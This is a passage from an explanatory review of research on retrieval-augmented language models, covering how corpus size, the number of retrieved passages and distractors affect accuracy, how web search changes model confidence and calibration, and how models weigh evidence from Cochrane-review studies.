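Enlarging a corpus usually changes its quality too. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compared corpora by giving GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, passages from one corpus at a time to answer the same medical questions. The questions came from PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of medical research papers, and MedQA, which uses medical exam questions.

| Corpus | PubMedQA | MedQA |
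|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 36.7% | 61.5% |
| Wikipedia | 57.4% | 63.6% |
| The web | 60.2% | 66.3% |
| Medical literature | 68.5% | 67.0% |
| Medical literature and Wikipedia | 68.7% | 67.3% |

Retrieval from the medical corpus scored about eight points higher than retrieval from the web on PubMedQA, where the answers are in the medical literature. On MedQA, the difference was less than a point, which could be chance. Adding Wikipedia to the medical corpus made almost no difference to either score. As in the trillion-token study, irrelevant material did little harm as long as the retriever could still find the right passages. On PubMedQA, the web's much larger size did not make up for whatever relevant passages were missing or ranked too low.

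A corpus of four documents did well in a study of long COVID, an illness with no agreed treatment. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, built a chatbot that could draw on different collections and asked it 20 questions written by a specialist. The four documents were a clinical guideline and three systematic reviews. Other collections contained the guideline alone, the 110 papers it cited, or all of PubMed, with more than 39 million records. GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs for relevance, coverage and whether the retrieved text supported them. Answers based on the four documents won 57.5% to 65% of the overall comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

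With 20 questions, 65% is 13 wins, and if the two systems were equally good, a given system would win at least 13 about 13% of the time. The researchers also used a different search method for PubMed than for the small collections, and the judge did not score accuracy directly. The individual answers are more informative than the win rate. The chatbot that searched PubMed recommended exercise training, based on a review that extrapolated from other diseases. Long COVID specialists caution that standard exercise programs can make symptoms worse. The answer based on four documents said that any activity must be tailored to the patient and acknowledged gaps in the evidence.

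A curated corpus can also make answers worse. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested three retrieval methods on 500 questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, using about 160,000 passages from medical textbooks. All three scored below the same model without retrieval. Selective retrieval improved accuracy on MedQA, where the passages came from StatPearls, a medical reference work that matched the questions better. The questions and the corpus both changed, so we can't be sure that the better match was responsible. However, *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that retrieving from textbooks significantly improved accuracy on other medical questions.

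Curation therefore seems to help only if the selected documents answer the questions people ask. This is hard to ensure for a general research tool, because its designers don't know the questions in advance. A large corpus with a good ranking method is then safer than a small corpus on the wrong subject. For a narrow subject such as long COVID, an expert can choose the documents.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

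However large the corpus, someone must also decide how many of the retrieved passages to put in front of the model. Suppose a system retrieves *k* passages. Its accuracy, *A*, is roughly

$$A(k) \approx C(k) \times R(k)$$

where *C* is the share of questions for which the passages include the answer, and *R* is the share of those questions that the model then gets right. Retrieving more passages raises *C*, but it can lower *R* if the extra passages confuse the model. Accuracy goes up only if *C* rises by a larger factor than *R* falls.

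*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) shows both effects. It gave Llama-2 7B questions from Natural Questions, along with text from a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The last column of the table is the third divided by the second. It slightly overstates how well the model read the passages, because the model could answer some questions from memory.

| Passages retrieved | Answer among them (*C*) | Model correct (*A*) | Implied reading success (*R*) |
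|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 16.2% | 65% |
| 2 | 35.7% | 18.7% | 52% |
| 4 | 47.8% | 18.7% | 39% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 21.1% | 35% |

With ten passages instead of one, the retrieved text was 2.4 times as likely to contain the answer, but accuracy rose by only 30% in relative terms. Most of the improvement in retrieval therefore did not lead to more correct answers. Accuracy was highest at eight passages (22.0%) and slightly lower at ten.

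In a more controlled test, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama-2 a passage known to contain the answer, then added distractors. With the right passage alone, the model answered 56% of questions correctly. A single distractor reduced this to between 43% and 46%, depending on the order of the passages. Eighteen distractors reduced it to 38% if the right passage came last, next to the question, and to 18% if it was in the middle.

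Random passages did less harm and sometimes helped. With eighteen of them, accuracy stayed at 56% when the right passage came last but fell to 30% when it was in the middle. Adding fifteen random passages to four retrieved ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that unrelated text may stop the model from focusing too much on a few passages, but they did not establish the cause.

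The point at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the retriever. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with two retrievers on Natural Questions. At 40 passages, recall was 90% for the stronger retriever and 73% for the weaker one, BM25. With the stronger retriever, every model's accuracy rose at first, then leveled off or fell sharply. With BM25, accuracy generally kept rising or dipped only slightly.

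This follows from the formula. A strong retriever usually places the answer near the top, so *C* is already high after a few passages and can't rise much further. A weak retriever may place it thirtieth, so reading further down the list can still raise *C*. Jin and colleagues also combined one correct passage with wrong passages from different retrievers, and found that models made more errors when the wrong passages came from stronger retrievers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of the leading models, performed well with random passages but not with those from strong retrievers.

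### Separating the number of documents from their length

In those experiments, every extra passage also made the text longer, so a model might fail because it handles long texts poorly rather than because the passages compete with one another. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate these two explanations.

The experiment used 2,417 questions that require combining several facts, such as "What is the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics?" To answer this, the model must find the host city (St. Louis), its state (Missouri), and that state's average summer temperature. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four contained the necessary facts and the rest were distractors.

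The researchers removed distractors to create versions with 15, 10 and 8 documents, and a final version with only the two to four that contained the necessary facts. Each time, they lengthened the remaining documents with surrounding text from the same Wikipedia pages to restore the original total length. They also kept the facts in about the same positions, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text.

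Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 did worse with more documents. For most models, using fewer documents improved scores by 5% to 10%, though the effect was weaker in the smaller versions. Qwen2 scored about the same throughout, and slightly better with 8 or 10 documents. The input length did not change, so it can't explain why the other models did worse.

Levy and colleagues then replaced the related distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs, and the large models' scores rose as the number of documents increased. This suggests that the damage came from the original distractors' similarity to the question, not from the large number of documents itself. The researchers may have unintentionally varied this similarity in the main experiment, because they selected distractors that resembled the question but lengthened documents with whatever text came before or after on the page. The version with 20 documents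 therefore probably contained more competing material than the version with three, even at the same length.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* by holding the number of passages and their length nearly fixed. They gave two very small models 20 passages, one of which contained the answer. In the first version, the other 19 were the retriever's highest-ranked wrong passages. In the second, they replaced 15 of these with much lower-ranked passages.

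Phi-2 gave the exact answer 52.5% of the time when it had only the right passage. This fell to 24.5% with 19 strong distractors and rose to 30.5% after the swap. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were similar, at 51.5%, 22.0% and 26.5%, though the last increase could be due to chance. Competition between passages therefore caused some of the loss, but the swap recovered at most about a fifth of it. The rest could come from the amount of text or from the four strong distractors that remained. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gain in exact answers disappeared when the passages were 80 words long instead of 50, so the size of the effect depends on details of the setup.

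### Do newer models still get distracted?

Most of those models are small or several years old. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the decline persists in some systems, but that the strongest models lose much more from missing evidence than from extra text.

*Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) found the older pattern in two specialist scientific fields, with performance peaking at three passages in one and five in the other, then declining. *MINTEval* (2026) also found that performance generally fell as distractors were added, but in its test unrelated distractors harmed the RAG system most. The test mixed sentences from novels into lists of simple facts, and the retriever kept returning the sentences from novels. Random text is therefore harmless only if it doesn't displace useful text.

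In *IRB* (2026), all the models tested did well when the top five documents included all the necessary information. When some was missing, correctness fell sharply, but frontier models did not invent more answers. That is a good sign for reliability, although a set of five documents can include only a few distractors.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on much longer texts. Each of its 50 questions about the news required two to four facts from different articles. The ten highest-ranked passages included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Given these passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini 3 Flash answered 44%. When the models instead received every article that contained a necessary fact, plus 20 others (about 240,000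 characters in total, on average), accuracy rose to 86% for GPT-5, 82% for Claude and 78% for Gemini.

The models coped with a great deal of irrelevant text, but the test was easier than real research in two ways. The right articles were always present, and the 20 others were chosen at random instead of for how closely they matched the question. When Banerjee and colleagues gave the models the 200 highest-ranked passages instead, all three were less accurate, even though the amount of text was similar. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because some facts were still missing or because the closely matched passages were more distracting than random articles.

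A second test used the same documents for both approaches. Each question concerned one research paper in a group of 11 from the same field. On 38 answerable questions, all five frontier models did better when they read all 11 papers than when they read three retrieved paragraphs. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.70 with the full papers and 0.57 with the best selection of paragraphs. For models this strong, giving them too little text can be riskier than giving them too much, at least when the retriever often misses the right paragraph.

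Distractors may be more harmful when an agent searches repeatedly, because one mistake can influence the next query. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls this a distractor latch. A question about one substance might lead the agent to collect mostly passages about a similar one. On science questions that the models could not answer from memory, accuracy was 84.8% in runs without a latch and 30.9% in runs with one, and every model tested was less accurate with a latch. However, hard questions probably cause both latches and wrong answers, so latches may explain only part of the gap.

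Training can make models more resistant to distractors. *RAGShaper* (2026) trained a search agent on examples that included distractors, and it gave exact answers 48.8% of the time on average, compared with 33.8% for a version trained only on clean examples. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a training method greatly improved a small model's overall score in the presence of distractors but barely changed its results on three retrieval tests. On one of them, its score fell from 73.8 to 72.4.

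### Searching widely and reading selectively

The experiments on corpus size and on the number of passages seem to conflict because they change different parts of the formula. A larger corpus can raise *C* by including answers that a smaller one lacks. If the ranking is good and the model still reads only three or five passages, *R* need not fall much. Giving the model more passages also raises *C*, but each extra passage is another chance for it to make a mistake. This favors searching a large corpus, ranking the results well and giving the model only a select few, much as systematic reviewers search broadly and then reject most of what they find.

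Narrowing the set of passages before they are well ranked can make answers less accurate. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) reports that one distractor lowered an older model's performance by more than 26% on questions that needed two facts. The paper then tested retrieving only as many passages as each question required. Even when the system was always given the right number, it produced the exact answer 12.8% of the time, compared with 14.1% for a system that always took five passages. The necessary passages were not always ranked first, so the shorter list left some of them out. In a setup with a better ranking method, having a language model choose the best passages from a list of candidates raised exact answers from 17.7% to 19.9%.

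The right amount of text to give a model also depends on the model. In *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small program to choose how much text to pass on. It selected fewer passages for open-weight models than for stronger commercial ones, and its selections led to better answers than giving the models everything. They also found cases in which several passages each led to the right answer alone but to a wrong answer together. A tool that checked its sources one at a time would miss this problem.

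Nearly all of these experiments used questions with one short right answer, which makes extra reading look less valuable than it would be in a research report. Once a model has found the answer, a second passage that confirms it doesn't raise the score, and one that disputes it can only lower the score. A report on vitamin D and colds would need both kinds of passage. It would also need trials of different doses and age groups, so a passage that is a distractor for one claim could be the main evidence for another.

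In the study by Wang and colleagues, which used a corpus of 42,587 documents, BM25 with five passages scored slightly higher overall than the browsing agent. But on questions that tested whether an answer was complete, the agent scored 56 and BM25 scored 27. The agent's longer exploration also led it to sometimes give an unsupported answer when the corpus did not contain the answer, while the models that read five passages usually declined to give one.

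## Experiments on search and confidence

Most of the experiments that varied corpus size or the number of documents measured accuracy but not the system's confidence. Psychologists measured both in people long before language models existed, and found that extra information can raise confidence much more than accuracy. Search can also make language models more confident in their wrong answers, but it usually reduces the number of wrong answers they give.

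### People given more and more information

Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the case history of one man in four parts. The first part was a short summary, and the others covered his childhood, his education and his adult life. After each part, the participants answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behavior and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%.

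Average accuracy rose from 26% after the first part, the summary, to 28% after the last, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The participants' overconfidence therefore grew from 7 percentage points to 25. They also changed fewer answers as they read on, about 13 of the 25 after the second part and 8 after the fourth. They may have formed an early impression of the man and fitted the later material to it.

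In *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) had people predict the results of college football games from statistics revealed a few at a time. Confidence rose more than accuracy. The researchers suggest that people don't take into account their limited ability to use extra information.

Neither experiment shows that information is useless. Oskamp's participants scored only slightly above chance throughout, so the case history may have contained little relevant to the questions. The danger is that people become more confident as they read more, whether or not the reading makes them more accurate. An AI tool could have the same problem if it treats having searched as a reason to be confident.

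### Confidence in wrong answers

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a tool changes how confident a model is when it is wrong. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model that is very small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model answered questions from memory, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and with the tool after training that rewarded correct answers. The tool was a Wikipedia search for factual questions and, for math problems, a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes and returns the result.

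The researchers took the questions that the model got wrong in all three settings and averaged its stated confidence on them in each setting. For example, if there were two such questions and the model stated 80% and 90% confidence from memory but 94% and 98% after searching, the average would rise from 85% to 96%. Using the same questions matters because search corrects many of the easier mistakes, so averaging over all wrong answers would compare different sets of questions.

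| Questions | Tool | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with tool, after training | Confidence when wrong, from memory | Confidence when wrong, with tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (needs facts from several articles) | Search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 85.9% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | Code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 96.8% | 86.8% |
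| AIME 2025 (competition math) | Code | 15.7% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | Code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 89.0% |

Both tools improved accuracy, but search made the model more confident in its remaining mistakes, while code made it less confident. Both access to search and training contributed to the increase. On Natural Questions, access alone raised the model's confidence by about 2 points, and training added nearly 5 more. On HotpotQA, each added a little over 5 points.

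Xuan and colleagues think the difference comes from the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes and returns an error message, which alerts the model to the problem. A search nearly always returns results, even when none of them answers the question. The model may then mistake these results for an answer, especially if the passages share words with the question. It may also treat the search itself as "due diligence".

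This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. If it is right, giving the model a search tool that reports when it has found nothing useful should lower its confidence in wrong answers. The math results could also have another cause, since the model began with about 97% confidence in its wrong answers and had almost no room to become more confident. The trained model was still poorly calibrated with code, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 0.69 on the two AIME sets.

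### Did calibration get worse overall?

Xuan and colleagues report that calibration deteriorated markedly with search. Their measure can't establish that, because it leaves out every question the model got right in any of the three settings. A rough calculation suggests that calibration on Natural Questions improved. Answering from memory, the model got 15.5% of questions right. If its average confidence was about 88%, as it was on the questions it got wrong in all three settings, it was overconfident by about 72 points. After training with search, it got 43.1% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.528, or about 53 points. Its accuracy had risen much more than its confidence.

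The model with search made far fewer mistakes, and its stated confidence was probably closer to its overall accuracy. But its stated confidence in the remaining wrong answers was about 95%, so a user who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed most of the mistakes.

In a later test in the same paper, the trained model answered the 1,000 short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It got 34.8% right, with an ECE of 0.610. Its accuracy rose to 76.2% when it used a commercial service to search a much larger corpus, the live web. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, its average overconfidence on the web can't have been more than 23.8 points. Two other small models improved from 40.7% to 70.3% and from 42.2% to 85.3%.

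The wider corpus therefore greatly improved accuracy and must have reduced the model's average overconfidence. However, the web service also used a different ranking method and had more recent documents. SimpleQA Verified is a public test, so some web pages may contain its questions and answers. Searching the web could improve accuracy less on new questions.

### Commercial models with web search

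The largest model that Xuan and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters, and they say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger ones. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An updated version reports results from August 2026. The models answered 783 questions about facts from before their training ended, such as who held an office in a particular year. They answered once without web search and once with up to two searches allowed, and each time gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

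The last column of the table below, which is not from the paper, shows the share of answers each model got wrong with search. That share is also the most that overconfidence alone could contribute to the ECE. A model that gets 90% of its answers right can't be overconfident by more than 10 points on average, because it can't be more than 100% sure. The limit still holds when the answers are split into bins, because the gap in each overconfident bin can be no larger than that bin's share of wrong answers.

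| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | ECE without search | ECE with search | Most that overconfidence could add, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.093 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.132 |

Kale concludes that search made all four models more accurate but systematically overconfident. But if the reported ECE covers all 783 answers, every model's ECE with search is too high to come from overconfidence alone, though only just for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of it must then come from underconfidence, meaning that the models would have given many correct answers low confidence scores.

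Kale does not say which answers the ECE covers. It might cover only those that followed a search, which would have a higher error rate because models tend to search on hard questions. According to the paper, GPT-5 searched on 655 questions and got about 20% of those wrong, an error rate high enough for an ECE of 0.17. But that would be about 131 wrong answers, and an accuracy of 90.7% on 783 questions allows only 73.

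The paper's other calibration measure, the Brier score, doesn't settle the matter. It is the average squared gap between each confidence score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GPT-5's Brier score with search was 0.29. If 20% of its answers were wrong, they would have contributed at most 0.20, even if it had been completely certain of each one. For the right answers to contribute the other 0.09, its confidence in them would typically have been about two-thirds, which again does not look like general overconfidence.

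The accuracy figures also conflict with the paper's cost figures, which imply that search corrected about 258 of GPT-5's answers. An accuracy of 75.5% without search would have left only 192 to correct. Search probably did improve accuracy, since the reported gains are large for all four models, and this agrees with other studies. But the claim that search made these models overconfident needs a clearer account of the data before anyone relies on it.

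Some of Kale's other results do not depend on the ECE. In the search condition, GPT-5-mini was right on 94.3% of the questions it answered without searching, 85.7% of those on which it searched once, and 65.2% of those on which it searched twice. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 78.6%, 77.7% and 35.1%. A model is more likely to search again when its first attempt has failed, so these results don't mean that a second search does harm. They do mean that a long record of searching is a poor reason to trust an answer, because when two models answer similar questions, the one that searched twice may have had more trouble.

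Kale also simulated a rule that let the model search only when its confidence without searching fell below a threshold. This gave better results than searching on the same share of questions chosen at random, so the model's confidence before a search helped show which answers needed checking. A research tool could record that first score and show it beside the final one, so that users could see which claims depended entirely on what the search found.

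### What different kinds of passage do to confidence

Those studies recorded what happened when a model searched, so they can't show which retrieved passages affected its confidence. Liu and colleagues controlled the passages, giving a model one that contained the correct answer and two more of a single type: irrelevant passages, distractors (on the topic but without the answer), or passages that supported a wrong answer. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the added passages, and the researchers varied the position of the passage with the correct answer.

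The table shows results for two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters. The ECE figures are averages over four sets of short questions, and the ranges show how much they varied with the position of the correct passage. The confidence results come from two of the four sets.

| Passages | Average confidence | ECE, Llama-3.1 | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | – | 0.093 | 0.108 |
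| With two irrelevant passages | Higher | 0.162 to 0.164 | 0.116 to 0.124 |
| With two distractors | Higher | 0.139 to 0.145 | 0.127 to 0.137 |
| With two contradictory passages | About the same | 0.445 to 0.525 | 0.462 to 0.509 |

The results for the first two additions resemble those of the experiments on people. The extra passages could not help answer the question, but the models still became more confident. For Llama-3.1, even completely irrelevant text raised the ECE by about 0.07. Part of that increase could come from lower accuracy, because ECE reflects both accuracy and confidence, but nothing in the passages justified the rise in confidence.

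Contradictory passages did much more damage, this time by leaving confidence about level when it should have fallen sharply. A careful reader with one source for an answer and two against it would be much less sure than a reader with a single source. The models tended to pick one answer and state it as confidently as if nothing had contradicted it. Broader retrieval can reveal disagreement that a narrow search misses, as the transplant handbooks showed, but that benefit is lost if the model reads the conflicting sources and reports the same confidence as before.

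The confidence scores also became less useful for finding mistakes. When Llama-3.1 received only the correct passage, a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one 68% of the time. When contradictory passages followed the correct one, this fell to 43%, so the wrong answer more often had the higher score. When all the passages supported a wrong answer, the ECE reached 0.777.

One set of results in the same paper, however, showed better calibration with more passages. Liu and colleagues tested four models on mixtures of good and bad passages, first with three passages per question and then with five. With a standard prompt, the ECE was lower with five passages for all four models on both question sets common to the two tests. For Llama-3.1 on Natural Questions, it fell from 0.465 to 0.371. The five-passage mixtures may have had a smaller proportion of contradictory passages, which would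 explain the improvement. More passages did not necessarily make calibration worse, and their content seems to have mattered more than their number.

All four models were small, and Gemini wrote the contradictory passages to support a specific wrong answer, whereas real sources often disagree for reasons that a reader can examine, such as different doses or groups of patients. Stronger models may handle conflict better. But these four were also poorly calibrated with real passages from Wikipedia, where each had an average ECE above 0.4.

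### Cases in which search improved calibration

An early study, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki et al., 2024), tested language models on medical questions and measured their confidence from their internal probabilities. Accuracy and calibration both varied greatly with the model, the settings and the prompt format. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models were far weaker than current ones and did not run their own searches.

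The most striking result in favor of search comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many of the conclusions in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels from 300 of these statements and asked language models to supply them. This tests whether a model can judge how sure experts are, not whether it can judge how sure to be of its own answers. A research tool needs the first ability too, because it has to report how well established a finding is.

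Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time. Three educated people without expert knowledge of the climate scored 36.2%. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%. Search also reduced both models' tendency to choose labels that were too high. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models had lacked the right evidence, not the ability to reason about it.

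A simpler explanation is that the model may have found the answer itself by searching. The IPCC's reports are public, and the label appears in brackets at the end of the sentence the model was given. The paper does not mention any attempt to block the reports, and it does not test how much of the improvement came from finding them. The score of 89.3% might therefore mean that the model had become good at weighing evidence about the climate, or only that it had found the right page. Repeating the test with the IPCC's website and all copies of its reports blocked would help separate the two. Testing the model on statements from a report that had not yet come out would be even better.

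The experiments without search don't have this problem, and they also parallel Oskamp's results. The researchers let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer before it chose a label. A little reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 45.0%, but more reasoning reduced it to as low as 35.7%. As the limit on reasoning rose from zero to 384 tokens, its average overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. The model had no new evidence, so the longer reasoning alone made it more confident.

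### Forecasts with and without search

Forecasting makes it much harder to look up the answer, because the event has not happened yet. It also removes the need for a separate confidence score, since the forecast is itself a probability. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 yes-or-no events on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on matters such as elections, sports results and economic data. Each model made forecasts at five points while betting was open, with and without web search. The researchers limited the search to pages from before the forecast date and did not tell the models the betting odds.

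They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which punishes confident mistakes severely. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81, where lower is better. They then compared each model with the probabilities implied by the market's prices:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\text{Brier score of the market}}$$

This Brier skill score (BSS) is zero if the model does as well as the market and positive if it does better. Search improved the overall scores of all ten models by between 0.14 and 0.59. None beat the market overall, although the best, Claude Opus 4.5, came close with a score of −0.068.

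The averages conceal large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Models that search improved | Average change in BSS |
|---|---|---|
| Economic data | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

In politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but did much worse with search (−0.484). Lee and colleagues suggest that the public web has less of the information that matters in some subjects. It may also contain more commentary that sounds informative but does not help predict the result. A model that treated this commentary as evidence would become more certain without becoming more accurate. The study can't confirm this, because the Brier score combines accuracy and calibration in a single number. A worse score could come from more extreme probabilities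 or from leaning toward the wrong outcome.

The effect of search also depended on timing. Just before betting closed, when news reports had probably made the outcome of many events fairly clear, search raised every model's score, by 0.73 to 1.71. Just after betting opened, it lowered the scores of three of the ten models and left one unchanged. Over all five dates, search lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each subject had only 30 events, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

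The study also offers a little evidence on the number of searches. Claude Opus 4.5 did worst with one to three searches (−0.811) and best with four to seven (0.109). It did slightly worse with eight to twelve (0.007), and worse again with thirteen or more (−0.115). Because Claude decided how often to search, it may have searched most on the hardest questions. To isolate the effect of extra searches, researchers would have to assign the number at random.

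### Training for calibration and its cost

If search makes a model overconfident, one remedy is to train the model to report its confidence more accurately. The usual way of training a search agent gives it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives it no reason to admit doubt, since a confident wrong answer costs no more than a hesitant one. Xuan and colleagues tested rewards that also depend on the stated confidence. One of them is

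$$R = c - \lambda\,(q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much calibration counts. With λ = 1, a right answer at 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and a wrong one at 80% earns −0.64. A model can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by stating zero confidence, which earns 0.

The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions. The last column is the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

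| What the training rewarded | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 60% |
| Right answers, with a penalty for too many searches | 43.4% | 0.479 | 61% |
| Right answers and calibration, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 94% |
| Right answers and calibration, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 68% |
| Right answers and calibration, with a guaranteed margin | 45.5% | 0.303 | 70% |

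With λ = 1, the model became very well calibrated but lost almost half of its right answers. The reward formula helps explain the loss. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and reports *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* − λ*p*(1 − *p*), which becomes *p*² when λ = 1. On a hard question, raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 then increases the expected reward by only 0.01. Training therefore does little to encourage better answers to hard questions, and a wrong answer given with zero confidence brings no penalty. With λ = 1/3, the same improvement increases the expected reward by 0.07.

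The last reward in the table gives at least 1 for any right answer, however low the confidence, and at most 0 for any wrong answer. Within those limits, the reward rises with confidence when the answer is right and falls with confidence when it is wrong. Across three small models and three sets of questions, this method reduced the ECE every time. Accuracy rose in several cases and never fell by more than 0.7 points. But the ECE was still between 0.11 and 0.33, so the models remained poorly calibrated on most of the tests.

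The severe version might still suit someone who could not check any answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get only about 223 right, but its confidence scores would separate those from the rest very well. Someone who intended to check every answer would prefer the gentler version, which would get about 455 right but leave the user less sure which they were. The effect on accuracy also depended on the model and the questions. With λ = 1, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.2% on Natural Questions but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA Verified.

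Discouraging searches was not a reliable alternative. For the smallest model, the penalty for too many searches slightly reduced the ECE without reducing accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, it raised the ECE on Natural Questions from 0.452 to 0.543 and cut accuracy from 45.7% to 36.3%.

Liu and colleagues trained their models to judge the passages before stating their confidence. The models learned three rules: ignore irrelevant passages, rely on memory if no passage is useful, and do the same if the passages contradict each other. For each training question, the researchers had the model write 16 responses. They discarded those that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the rules, and from the rest kept the one whose confidence best matched whether its answer was right. About 2,000 such examples were enough to train each model.

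Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.411 to 0.266 for Llama-3.1 and by 0.09 to 0.10 for the other three models. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for those three but fell by about 5 points for Llama-3.1, whose calibration improved most. Putting the rules in the prompt, without training, produced between a third and two-thirds of the reduction in ECE. A user of a commercial tool could try that today, though the effect might differ on a stronger model.

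In one example, three passages each gave a different home planet for a character in *The Simpsons*. Before training, Llama-3.1 identified the conflict, chose a wrong planet and reported 80% confidence. After training, it identified the passages as unreliable and reported 10% confidence.

The rule about conflicting passages makes sense for a trivia question but would be a poor rule for research. If trials of vitamin D disagree, a tool should compare their size, quality and participants, not set them aside and answer from memory. Memory is even less useful for events after the model's training. The tool should try to resolve the conflict first, and lower its confidence if it can't.

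Both training methods also need questions with known answers, but long reports often address questions that have none. Xuan and colleagues leave such reports to future work, and Liu and colleagues point out that a single confidence score can't show which parts of a long text are wrong.

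## Whether AI systems can tell strong sources from weak ones

A research tool has to find conflicting sources before it can weigh them. Suppose its report claims that vitamin D prevents colds, although a large, careful trial found no effect. The tool may have missed the trial, or it may have read the trial and given more weight to a supplement shop's page. A better search engine could help in the first case but not the second.

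To select sources, an AI system has to choose what to read and decide how much weight to give it. The finished report often doesn't show which step went wrong, so experiments have to test them separately. Researchers can test weighing by giving every model the same documents. They can test choosing by asking questions that are easy to answer from the right page, or by recording which pages an agent retrieved.

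### Weighing the studies behind Cochrane reviews

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions that tests only how well models weigh evidence they are given. The researchers took conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies that the reviewers had used, in full where the text was freely available and as abstracts otherwise. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. Models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

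The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Poor searching can't explain the errors, because the models didn't search. Missing data could explain a few, since the researchers kept questions even when studies carrying up to 25% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis lacked usable numbers.

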